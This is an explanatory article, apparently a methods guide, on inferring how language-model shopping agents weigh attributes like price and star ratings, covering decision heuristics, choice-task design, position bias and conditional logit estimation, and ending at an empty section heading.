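# Measuring how language models weigh competing attributes in everyday decisions

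## What it means to weigh attributes

Language models now choose products, hotel rooms and flights for people, and most of these choices involve a trade-off that the person never spelled out. Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a language model that can search, click and buy, to order headphones, and it finds two suitable pairs. One costs $60 and has an average customer rating of 4.1 stars out of 5, while the other costs $80 and has 4.5 stars. Whichever pair the agent orders, it has in effect decided whether an extra 0.4 stars is worth $20. Researchers can find out how a model makes such trade-offs by giving it many similar choices with different prices and ratings, then inferring the trade-off from its picks. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied human choices this way for more than half a century, and most of the methods come from their work.

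The features on which the options differ, here price and customer rating, are their attributes. The weight of an attribute is how much a given change in it changes the chooser's valuation of an option, as far as the choices reveal it. The most common account of how a chooser uses weights is the weighted sum: multiply each attribute by its weight, add the results, and pick the option with the highest total. For an option with values x₁ to xₙ on n attributes, and weights w₁ to wₙ, the total is

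V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weight on price is negative because a higher price makes an option worse. Suppose each dollar subtracts one point and each star adds 80. The more expensive headphones then score higher, at 80 × 4.5 − 80 = 280, than the cheaper ones, at 80 × 4.1 − 60 = 268.

Doubling both weights would double both totals and leave the choice unchanged. The choice depends on the ratio of the weights, which gives the exchange rate, or how much of one attribute, usually price, the chooser gives up for a stated gain in another. Here it is $80 per star. The two pairs would tie at $50 per star, because 0.4 of a star would then be worth $20. If a chooser follows a weighted sum and takes the more expensive pair, that choice shows only that its rate is above $50. Estimating the rate more precisely requires many choices with different gaps, and usually a statistical model such as the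 conditional logit, which adds random noise to the weighted sum.

Raw weights are easy to misread because they depend on the units. A chooser's weight of 80 on stars becomes 8 if ratings are measured in tenths of a star, so a weight of 80 on stars and 1 on dollars does not mean that the rating is eighty times as important as the price. In *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) treat weights as the relative importance of attributes, but every attribute in their simulations has the same numerical range. Dollars and stars have different ranges, which is one reason to prefer exchange rates.

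### Other ways to choose

The weighted sum is a compensatory rule, meaning that a large enough advantage on one attribute can make up for a disadvantage on another. Under a noncompensatory rule, some disadvantages cannot be made up for, however good the option is otherwise. Adding a third pair of headphones and a third attribute is enough to show how the main rules of both kinds work.

| Headphones | Price | Customer rating | Battery life |
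|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | 4.1 stars | 40 hours |
| B | $80 | 4.5 stars | 30 hours |
| C | $120 | 4.7 stars | 35 hours |

If an hour of battery life is worth 50 cents and a star is still worth $80, the weighted sums are 288 points for A, 295 for B and 273.5 for C, so the chooser takes B.

Lexicographic choice is the simplest of the noncompensatory rules. The chooser compares all the options on the most important attribute and takes the best one, moving on to the next attribute only if there is a tie. If rating is the most important attribute, the chooser picks C, and would still pick it at $500. Take-the-best works the same way but is used for inference, where the chooser is guessing at a fact. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) describes it for someone judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If the person has heard of only one of them,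 they choose that one. Otherwise they recall the cue that best predicts population, and move on to the next-best cue only if the first doesn't separate the two cities. Cues are ranked by validity, the share of cases in which a cue points to the right answer when it separates two options. For instance, when only one of two cities has a team in the top soccer league, that city is the larger one 87% of the time. In a choice between products, importance to the buyer takes the place of validity.

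Under strict lexicographic choice, even a trivial lead on the top attribute decides the outcome, which is an obvious weakness. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied the lexicographic semiorder, a version in which the chooser ignores differences below a threshold. With a threshold of half a star and all three products on the page, the chooser rules out A, treats B and C as tied on rating, and picks B because it is cheaper than C. But the same rule produces a cycle when the products are compared in pairs. The chooser picks A over B because their ratings are within the threshold, at 0.4 stars apart, and A is cheaper. The chooser picks B over C for the same reason, but C over A because C's rating is 0.6 stars higher. A weighted sum can't produce such a cycle except through noise, because it gives each product one total, and totals can always be ranked.

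Tversky showed that people can be led into cycles of this kind. He offered students pairs of gambles in which neighboring gambles differed slightly in the chance of winning and more visibly in the prize. Eight students whose choices in a screening session had shown signs of the pattern returned for five weekly sessions. Six of them produced cycles, and the result was statistically significant for five. He chose both the students and the gambles to produce the effect, so the study shows that cycles are possible but not how common they are. Birnbaum (2010) later found that very few people showed the cycles predicted by one prominent rule of this family, and that most combined information across attributes.

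In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) simulated a version of elimination by aspects in which the chooser drops every option that falls short of a cutoff on the most important attribute, then does the same with the next attribute, until one option remains. Suppose the cutoffs, in order, are at least 4.3 stars, at most $100 and at least 35 hours of battery life. The first removes A and the second removes C, so the chooser picks B without checking its battery life, which would have failed the third cutoff. In the probabilistic version in the lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models*, chance decides which aspect comes next, with stronger aspects more likely to come up, so the choice can vary with the order. Starting with battery life removes B, after which the price cutoff would leave A and the rating cutoff would leave C.

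In what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, the chooser checks the options one at a time and takes the first one that meets a cutoff on every attribute. With lenient cutoffs of 4.0 stars, $130 and 30 hours, all three headphones would pass, so the chooser takes whichever is listed first, which is A in the table above and C if the page reverses the order. None of the three passes the stricter cutoffs from the previous paragraph. Payne and colleagues had their simulated chooser pick at random in that case, though a real shopper might buy nothing. In their pilot runs, on attributes that ranged from 0 to 1,000, the most efficient cutoff was more lenient for satisficing (300) than for elimination by aspects (500).

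Finally, a chooser who uses tallying compares two options on each attribute, gives a point to the better one each time, and takes the option with more points. A beats both B and C on price and battery life and loses to both on rating, so A wins. It would still win with a rating of 2 stars, because tallying ignores the size of each difference. Unlike the lexicographic rule, tallying lets an advantage on one attribute offset a disadvantage on another. In an example from Gigerenzer and Goldstein, one city has the better value on the best cue, but the other has three favorable cues to the first city's two, so take-the-best picks the first city and tallying picks the second.

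So a chooser could pick any of the three headphones, depending on the rule. Inferring a model's rule from its choice is harder, because a weighted sum can also favor any of the three. If an hour of battery life is worth 50 cents, A wins when a star is worth less than $62.50, B wins between $62.50 and $187.50, and C wins above that. An agent that orders C may be considering only ratings, or it may be weighing all the attributes and placing a very high value on stars.

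Tallying, weighted sums and take-the-best lie on a continuum. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents propose theories of human choice, design experiments to separate them, and run the experiments on people recruited online. Participants chose between two products using the verdicts of several experts whose reliabilities they knew. After ten experiments with 250 people, two theories survived. One was a weighted sum in which each weight is the expert's reliability raised to some power. A power near 0 makes all the weights equal, which amounts to tallying when each verdict is a simple yes or no. A power of 1 uses the reliabilities as they stand. A large power gives take-the-best. For example, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, a power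 of 6 gives weights of roughly 0.53, 0.26, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02, so the top expert outweighs the other four combined. In the other surviving theory, people switched between take-the-best and a weighted sum from one trial to the next. Both theories fitted the choices far better than the textbook rules the system had started from.

*Error Theory* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) shows that the multinomial logit, a close relative of the conditional logit, is a special case of elimination by aspects. A logit model's good fit to someone's choices is therefore weak evidence that they were adding up the values of the attributes.

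### Why people simplify

The standard explanation for these rules in people is that they save effort at a tolerable cost in accuracy. Payne and colleagues made the idea measurable by breaking each rule into elementary steps, such as reading a value, comparing two values, adding, multiplying, or dropping an option. The number of steps a rule needs is its effort. For accuracy they asked how far a rule gets from random choice toward the best available weighted sum:

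accuracy = (V of the rule's pick − V of a random pick) / (V of the best pick − V of a random pick)

They ran each rule on thousands of randomly generated problems with two, five or eight options and two, five or eight attributes. The table gives the results without time pressure, for problems that could include an option worse than another on every attribute.

| Rule | Accuracy, weights fairly even | Accuracy, weights very uneven | Steps |
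|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 160 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.89 | 0.67 | 85 |
| Lexicographic | 0.69 | 0.90 | 60 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.67 | 0.66 | 87–88 |
| Counting attribute wins | 0.62 | 0.48 | 148 |
| Minimum cutoffs | 0.32 | 0.31 | 49 |

When one attribute dominates, a lexicographic chooser gets 90% of the benefit with well under half the work. When the attributes matter about equally, ignoring the weights is the better shortcut. Some of the rules score well only because the problems include plainly bad options. When Payne and colleagues removed the options that were worse than another on every attribute, the scores for counting attribute wins and for minimum cutoffs fell below 0.10, while the score for lexicographic choice barely changed. Time pressure also changes the ranking. With a limit of 50 steps and uneven weights, the weighted sum's score dropped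 to 0.28 because it often ran out of steps before reaching some of the options, while elimination by aspects scored 0.65.

People seem to adapt roughly as they should, given these figures. Payne and colleagues had sixteen Duke undergraduates choose among gambles whose details were hidden in boxes on a screen, which opened only while the mouse pointer was on them. When the students had 15 seconds to decide, they spent less time on each box (0.49 seconds against 0.67) and a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome. They also moved toward comparing gambles on one feature at a time, as a lexicographic chooser would, though this shift was small and only marginally significant. The shift was much larger when the probabilities, which act as the weights in a gamble, became more uneven. More uneven weights change the accuracy of each rule but leave its effort about the same,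 so the students were apparently responding to accuracy and not just saving effort.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein go further and argue that a simple rule may be as accurate as more complex methods. They tested take-the-best against tallying, multiple regression and other methods on every pair of Germany's 83 largest cities, using nine cues and simulated people with varying gaps in their knowledge. Take-the-best got 65.8% of the pairs right on average, against 65.7% for regression and 65.6% for tallying, and it looked up less than a third of the cue values. The result comes from one set of cities and may not hold for other data. The task also has a right answer, so a person can safely ignore a cue that adds little to the others. But a buyer who cares about battery life loses something by ignoring it, even if the rating predicts it well.

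More recent work retains the effort account but narrows it. Pachur (2022) found that the mental effort of processing information can favor a noncompensatory strategy even when people have all the information in front of them. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes a computer search for the strategies that make the best use of limited mental resources. The search found both take-the-best and the weighted sum, and its predictions were tested on more than 2,300 participants. On this view, each rule suits some conditions, and neither is a defect or an ideal.

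This gives little reason to expect a language model to follow the same rules. A model processes the whole of a short product table every time it answers, whichever rule its choice matches, so ignoring the battery column would save almost no computation. It also has no fifteen-second time limit. The effort account may apply better to an agent that has to open a separate page to find each battery life, because every lookup takes a step, much as it did for the students with their boxes.

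Simple rules could still appear in a model because it learned from people who use them. Some evidence for this comes from Centaur, a language model that researchers fine-tuned on people's recorded choices in 160 psychology experiments. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) ran their theory-finding system on Centaur's simulated choices alone, then tested the two resulting theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory combined a take-the-best search with a weighted sum for when no single cue was decisive. Its error in predicting how often people chose each product was 0.021, compared with 0.110 for plain take-the-best and 0.161 for tallying. Centaur has no effort to save in the human sense, but its choices were similar enough to people's that a theory based on them also fit people. However, its makers trained it specifically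 to reproduce human choices, and experiments are needed to find out whether a general-purpose shopping assistant has picked up the same habits from ordinary text.

### What there is to measure

If the reasons people use certain choice rules do not apply to language models, then we have to infer both a model's rule and the weight it gives each attribute from the model's own choices.

Comparing a model's weights with those of people or another model means little if the weights change whenever someone rephrases the request, so their stability has to be checked first. Suppose an agent behaves as though an extra star in a product's rating were worth $80 when asked to "find good headphones" and $30 when asked to "pick some headphones for me." The agent then has a different exchange rate for each wording, and there is no single rate to report.

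A decision rule is compensatory if an advantage on one attribute can make up for a disadvantage on another. An exchange rate of $80 per star, for example, implies that the agent would choose headphones rated one star lower if they were discounted by more than $80. If the agent instead chooses lexicographically by rating, it will take the higher-rated pair whatever the discount. A statistical model that assumes a weighted sum will still produce an exchange rate in that case, but the agent would never accept a trade at that rate. The difference matters to both buyers and sellers, since a seller with a mediocre rating can compete on price under a compensatory rule but not under a lexicographic one.

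Someone who has an agent make a purchase presumably wants something close to what they would have chosen themselves. But the agent might weigh star ratings twice as heavily as most shoppers do, or consider a feature that most shoppers ignore. To find out whether models' trade-offs differ from people's, researchers have to give both the same choices. They also have to decide which people to compare with, since buyers differ a good deal among themselves.

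All three questions are about what a model does, not whether it chooses well, though the field's vocabulary tends to blur the two. Goh and Stevens, like many others, call the weighted sum the normative model of choice between options with several attributes. Payne and colleagues also measure accuracy against the weighted sum, which scores 1.00 by definition, using weights that the simulation supplied. A lexicographic score of 0.90 means that the shortcut keeps 90% of the weighted sum's advantage. We would need a separate argument to show that a buyer who cares only about ratings is making a mistake.

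Answers about the German cities can be checked against population counts, but there is no comparable way to check whether a star is worth $30 or $80. For most everyday purchases, an exchange rate therefore only describes the model, and a surprising rate is not necessarily an error. Some choices can still be faulted. An agent that picks headphones that are more expensive, worse rated and shorter-lived than another pair on the page has chosen badly under any sensible weights. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking. And if the user asked for the cheapest pair with at least four stars, the correct choice is A, and an agent that orders C has made a mistake, however reasonable its own weights.

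## Designing the choice task and ruling out position bias

Researchers designing a choice task must decide whom the model is choosing for, how to present the options, and how the options differ. These decisions affect how to interpret the weights inferred from the model's choices. A poor design can produce weights that have little to do with the attributes, often because the model was choosing options by their position in the prompt.

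### Who the choice is for

A prompt can ask a model what it would buy, what would suit a typical person, or what would suit a particular customer. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) wanted a model to stand in for human shoppers, so they told it that it was a customer in a grocery store and asked whether it would buy a product at a given price.

Shopping agents buy for other people, so studies of them usually ask for a choice on someone else's behalf. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a simulated online shop called ACES. They told agents that the shopper had no particular requirements and asked them to judge what would work for "a typical person". Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, asked which of two products the model would recommend to a customer. Prompts like these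 show the default weights a model applies when the user states no priorities. But the model has to assume what the customer is like, so one model may put more weight on price than another only because it assumes a poorer shopper.

The third approach describes the user. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) added sentences such as "The user is on a tight budget." The stated preference then dominated the agents' choices and largely suppressed the effect of the other attributes. Describing the user therefore helps test whether an agent follows a request, but it hides how the agent weighs attributes by default.

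### Text prompt, product grid or web page

The simplest task is a text prompt with two options. Buecheler and colleagues showed models two product cards, each with a name, price, star rating, number of ratings and description, and asked for a one-word answer, "Left" or "Right". With this format, the researcher controls every word, and trials are cheap enough to run in large numbers. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 in their main audit.

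In ACES, the agent sees a screenshot of a results page with eight products in two rows of four. A choice among eight products gives more information than a choice between two, because it shows which product the agent preferred to seven others, but the analysis must then account for eight positions. Cherep and colleagues had agents use a working web shop. Their software, ABxLab, rewrites the shop's pages before the agent reads them. The agent starts with two product pages open in separate tabs, scrolls and clicks, and puts one product in its cart. This design is the closest to real use and also the most expensive. More than 80,000 trials took about 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 30,000 per trial. The agent may also miss a price because it didn't scroll far enough, which would look like indifference to price.

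A reasonable compromise is to run the main experiment as text and repeat part of it in other formats. *PriceBench* (2026), a set of 3,600 hotel-booking choices, includes reruns with reformatted prompts and with five options. The models still leaned the same way on price and quality, but the dollar amounts changed with the format. So an exchange rate measured with a two-option prompt may not apply on a web page.

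### Choosing the attribute levels

If the more expensive product also has the higher rating in every trial, a model that keeps picking it may be responding to the rating or treating the high price as a sign of quality. No statistical method can distinguish these explanations. Randomizing each attribute independently solves this problem.

Allouah and colleagues started from real Amazon listings and altered them for every trial. They multiplied each price by a random factor that fell between 0.74 and 1.35 about two-thirds of the time, so a $50 product would usually cost between $37 and $67. They moved each rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars, so a 4.5-star product could end up anywhere between 4.1 and 4.9. They also varied the number of reviews, shuffled the positions and randomly assigned badges such as "Sponsored". A product with a raised price was therefore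 as likely as any other to have its rating raised. The badges were not fully independent of each other, because a listing could carry only one.

If the gaps are too large, every choice goes the same way, and the results give only a bound on the exchange rate. Gaps that are too small may not affect the model's choices. Buecheler and colleagues used eight price premiums from 0 to 26% and spaced them more closely near zero, where most of the choices flipped.

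Cherep and colleagues took pairs of products from the shop's catalog, with prices up to 50% apart. Such pairs are realistic, but the products also differ in unrecorded ways. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with equal ratings, and then with equal ratings and prices. Once the prices were equal, the products that had been cheaper lost their advantage, which suggests that the agents had been responding to the price itself.

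Quality is harder to vary when it is described in words instead of given as a number. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had one model write five versions of each product, with price and quality rising together, and another model score the quality from 0 to 100. To separate the two attributes, they then raised the price of the better version in ten steps while keeping the descriptions fixed, and varied its description while keeping the prices fixed. They left out brand names because brands carry reputations that the researcher can't see or control.

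### Sampling choices or reading probabilities

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. Buecheler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and ran 24 trials for every pair of products at every price. If a model's true rate of choosing a product is 50%, the rate measured over 24 trials has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so they pooled the results over six pairs.

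An alternative to repeated sampling is to read the preference from the model's logits, the raw scores that the software turns into probabilities. Sun and colleagues asked each question once at temperature zero and recorded the difference between the logits of the two answers. A single call then shows both which answer the model prefers and how strongly. But logits were unavailable for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the researchers left both out of their analysis of price and quality sensitivity. The method also works better for models that answer immediately. A model that reasons first may have already chosen by the time it answers, and the final probabilities will then be close to 0 or 1. For many of the leading commercial models, repeated sampling is the only practical choice.

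### What the prompt leaves unstated

When a prompt describes only one product, the model has to infer what a shopper in a store would see on the rest of the shelf, and its inferences can change with the price. Gui and Toubia showed this with GPT-4o mini and 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the regular price. They asked the model to fill in facts that the prompt had left out. At higher prices, it gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product, and a later expiration date.

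Each guess is sensible because these things do go together in real stores, but the experiment was supposed to change only the price. If the model assumes the competitor's price has risen too, a price increase hardly makes the product a worse deal, and the model looks less sensitive to price than it is. Simulated purchases rose with price at first and then fell, while those of nearly 1,000 people in the same experiment fell as the price rose, as demand ordinarily does.

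Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity. "The product is priced at $5" could mean that the experimenter set the price to $5 or that a customer happened to find it at $5. The researcher wants the probability of a purchase when the experimenter sets the price, written P(purchase | do(price)) in causal inference. A model trained on records of ordinary shopping may instead give P(purchase | price), in which the price also carries information about the store, the product and its competitors.

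Stating more facts helps only up to a point. When the researchers gave the competitor's price, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. In a separate test, they increased the number of personal variables describing each simulated customer from 14 to 30, and the prediction error fell and then rose. Telling the model that the price had been drawn at random worked better, reducing the error by between 1% and more than 60% for every model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1.

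A choice between two fully described products avoids much of this guesswork. Buecheler and colleagues kept the second product's price visible and constant, so the model did not have to infer it. The competitor's price is just as prominent here as in the Coca-Cola test, but that does less harm because a shopping agent is supposed to compare listed prices. The model may still treat a higher price as a sign of better quality, in which case the weight on price reflects both the cost to the buyer and what the model infers about the product. Including more information about quality on the cards leaves less for the model to infer from price.

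### Position bias

When two options are equally good, a model usually picks one anyway. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), four open models compared texts that followed a set of instructions equally well. The models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although they gave the two texts identical scores 85% to 93% of the time when they rated them separately. The choice in such cases often results from position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the list or on the page.

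Researchers usually control for position bias by counterbalancing, or showing each pair equally often in both orders. Buecheler and colleagues also alternated which product carried the claim they were testing, such as "best-selling model", which gave four layouts with six trials each. Allouah and colleagues used eight products, which can appear in 40,320 orders, so they shuffled them at random and included the positions in their statistical model.

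Counterbalancing stops position from favoring one product, but the average across both orders can still be misleading. For example, suppose the two pairs of headphones from the previous section, A at $60 with 4.1 stars and B at $80 with 4.5 stars, are shown equally often in each order.

| Chooser | Picks A when A is first | Picks A when A is second | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
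| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans toward A and toward the first option | 100% | 40% | 70% |

The first chooser would score 50% even if B cost $500, so the last column alone isn't evidence that it finds A and B equally good, which would imply an exchange rate of $50 per star.

Position bias can hide a real preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzes experiments on whether models favor text written by models. Llama 3.1 70B preferred its own product descriptions in 63% of all trials, but for 72% of those descriptions, its pick changed when the order was reversed. Among the rest, it preferred its own text 83% of the time.

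#### How large the bias is

Some models choose almost entirely by position. In ABxLab, GPT-4.1 Nano was about 90 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it viewed that product first. In the tests by Buecheler and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B took the first option in about 97% of trials. *PriceBench* calls such models "position-locked" and warns that a booking platform could exploit them just by reordering its listings.

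Most models in ABxLab favored the second product, mainly when the two products were similar. On the original pairs, four of the 17 models showed a statistically significant order effect. With equal ratings, 13 did, and all of them except GPT-4.1 Nano favored the second product. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the second product grew from 2 points on the original pairs to 11 with equal ratings and 47 with equal ratings and prices. Position works as a tiebreaker for these models, which is a problem for measuring trade-offs because exchange rates come from close choices. Thirty people who saw the original pairs showed an order effect of 4 points, which was not significant.

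Buecheler and colleagues measured position bias by the price increase needed to offset it. Given identical products at the same price, all seven models in their main dataset almost always chose the first one. The researchers then raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. This took a premium of 1.0% for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and 14% for GPT-4o mini. For Amazon's Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, even 80% was not enough.

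The direction of the bias also depends on the task. GPT-4o favored the first option in those text prompts, choosing it in 56% of all trials with product claims and in about 65% of the trials where the claim had little effect. Given the same kind of cards as a screenshot, it chose the first option in every trial where prices were equal. But in ABxLab it favored the second product by 40 points when ratings and prices matched. So a correction measured in one format can't be reused in another.

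In ACES, which Allouah and colleagues ran in August and September 2025, all three main models favored the top row but differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it chose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. With Claude or GPT-4.1, moving up a row helped a seller as much as cutting the price by about half, but with Gemini it helped much less. Order also affected the models' choices when they received the products as a plain data list, so the bias doesn't come only from how they read images.

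Model updates can change position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview slightly favored the bottom row, while the official release that replaced it clearly favored the top one. The official release's bias then grew, although the model's name stayed the same. Being in the top row multiplied the odds that it would choose a product by 1.4 in August 2025 and by 1.9 in late September.

Telling the agents not to be influenced by position had only a weak effect. The table shows how much placing an option in the top row multiplied its odds of being chosen in the September runs. A value of 1 would mean no effect.

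| Model | Standard prompt | Told to ignore position | Also told the user is price-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Mentioning price sensitivity reduced position bias in Claude and GPT-4.1 more than the instruction about position did, probably because a clear criterion leaves fewer options nearly tied. It overcorrected Gemini's bias, so Gemini favored the bottom row instead.

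Position bias can be weak in models, and weaker than in people. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models and people chose songs from randomly ordered lists, and the bias was low for most models and higher for people. Most of the models in ABxLab and ACES have since been replaced, so the figures from those studies may not hold for newer models. Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and they still showed every pair in both orders and controlled for order in their regression.

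### Checks with one right answer

A model that passes the position test may still be misreading the options. To check, researchers can make one option better on a single attribute and equal on all the others, so that any sensible weights favor it. Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent picked one of the other seven. An agent choosing at random would do so 87.5% of the time.

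| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One product rated 0.1 stars higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

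Newer models mostly did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated option four times as often as its predecessor. Models failed less often when the ratings differed more, and none failed more than 7.3% of the time when ratings ranged from 3.0 to 4.5 stars.

The agents' responses when they failed fell into three groups. Some treated all the products as identical, apparently without noticing the difference. Some identified the best product but chose another without giving a reason. Others dismissed the difference as too small to matter, preferred the "standard" price, or attributed the lower price to a display error or an outdated listing. An agent that suspects a display error is assuming facts that the page doesn't give, as GPT-4o mini did with the groceries.

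These failures distort the estimated weights. If GPT-4o misses a 0.1-star advantage in most trials, an experiment using gaps that small will produce a very low weight for ratings, when the model may simply be failing to detect the difference.

Two-option tasks allow the same kind of check. Buecheler and colleagues offered models two identical products, one priced 10% higher. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more expensive one in 1% of trials, and Llama 3.3 70B never did. The figure was 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 35% for GPT-4o mini, 44% for Nova Micro and 50% for Llama-3.1-8B. Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B hardly respond to price, so an exchange rate in dollars means little for them.

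### Before reading the weights

A design should pass these checks before anyone interprets its weights:

1. The model gives usable answers. Buecheler and colleagues dropped Amazon's Nova Pro because 21% of its responses didn't yield a choice, and the trials that remain after such losses may not be typical.
2. The model rarely fails the checks with one right answer, at gaps as small as the smallest ones in the main experiment and in the same format.
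3. The model's picks follow the products when the order is reversed. This requires reporting the results separately for each order. A model that scores close to 50% on every comparison, as Llama-3.1-8B nearly did, should be left out of comparisons between models.
4. The choices vary. A model that picks the same product in 100% of trials has a preference, but its strength is unknown until the researcher widens the price gap.
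5. The attributes are uncorrelated with one another and with position in the trials that were actually run. Random assignment guarantees this only on average, and a small experiment can be unlucky.
6. The model stays the same throughout. Buecheler and colleagues reached GPT-4o through a general name that OpenAI can point to a new version at any time. As a partial safeguard, they collected all the product-claim trials for headphones on one day in July 2026 and all those for coffee machines on another.

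## Estimating weights from choices

An experiment that passes these checks produces a list of choices, each recorded with the attributes of every option shown. Researchers usually estimate weights from this list with a conditional logit, a statistical model that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1974. The model assumes that the chooser scores each option by a weighted sum of its attributes, plus some randomness, and picks the option with the highest score.

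### From weights to probabilities

Let V_j be the weighted sum for option j. The conditional logit adds a random term ε_j, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total:

U_j = V_j + ε_j

The random term stands for everything that affects the choice apart from the attributes in the formula. With two options, the chooser picks B over A when V_B + ε_B is greater than V_A + ε_A. The probability of picking B is therefore the probability that ε_A − ε_B is less than V_B − V_A.

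Working out that probability requires an assumption about the random terms. The conditional logit takes them to be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because the difference between two such draws follows a logistic curve with a simple formula:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_B − V_A)))

For any number of options, the same assumption gives:

P(j) = exp(V_j) / (exp(V_1) + … + exp(V_n))

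In the earlier headphone example, A costs $60 and has 4.1 stars, while B costs $80 and has 4.5. If the weights are −0.05 per dollar and 4 per star, the exchange rate is $80 per star. B's extra 0.4 stars add 1.6 and its extra $20 subtracts 1, so B leads by 0.6 and the chooser picks it 65% of the time.

Estimation reverses this calculation by finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The estimated weights are the model's coefficients. Adding one unit of an attribute to an option multiplies the odds of choosing it over any other option by exp(coefficient). With a coefficient of 4 per star, an extra 0.1 stars multiplies the odds by exp(0.4), or about 1.5.

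### Why only the ratios are exchange rates

The first section used weights of 80 per star and −1 per dollar for the same headphones. Without noise, those weights lead to the same choices as 4 and −0.05. In a conditional logit, the choice probabilities differ, because B leads by 12 instead of 0.6 and the chooser picks it more than 99.99% of the time. Both choosers would pay $80 for a star, but the one with the larger weights is far more consistent.

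A coefficient therefore reflects both how heavily the chooser weighs an attribute and how noisy the choices are. Choices alone cannot separate the two, because doubling every weight and the noise would leave every choice the same. The conditional logit fixes the noise at a standard size, so each coefficient is a weight divided by the amount of noise. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels the noise and leaves the exchange rate between the two attributes.

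In a language model, part of this noise is a setting that the researcher controls. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the rule for drawing the next token is itself a conditional logit. If u_i is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature, the software draws the token with probability

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / (exp(u_1/τ) + … + exp(u_n/τ))

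which is the formula above with the Gumbel noise multiplied by τ. Halving the temperature doubles every coefficient that a researcher would estimate from sampled one-token answers, and leaves the ratios alone. Two studies of the same model at different temperatures can thus report very different coefficients for the same preferences.

Models also differ widely in scale. In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The weight on return, which reflects the overall scale, ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B, a factor of almost 40. Risk aversion, the ratio of the risk weight to the return weight, varied by less than a factor of four. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had nearly the same risk aversion, at 0.009 and 0.008, although Gemma 2's return weight was six times Llama's. Anyone comparing only the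 raw coefficients would have concluded that return and risk both mattered far more in Gemma 2's choices.

*PriceBench* found the same thing for hotel bookings across 28 models. Among the models that responded to price, coefficients on the logarithm of price ranged from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. Models with large price coefficients also tended to have large coefficients on review scores (a correlation of 0.55), because choosing more consistently makes all of a model's coefficients larger. The ratio of the two coefficients removes this effect of scale, and a model's trade-off between price and reviews was then almost unrelated to how consistently it chose (a correlation of −0.09).

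The *PriceBench* models ran at temperature zero, so their choices involved no random draws. A conditional logit fitted to those choices still includes noise, which is the part of the models' behavior that the formula fails to describe. Logits allow a direct check, because they are the same every time a model reads a given prompt. For the seven open-weight models whose logits Buchanan and Foster could read, return and risk explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the logit gaps after a correction for position. The remaining 2% to 11% was variation the formula missed rather than randomness in the models.

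### The ACES experiment

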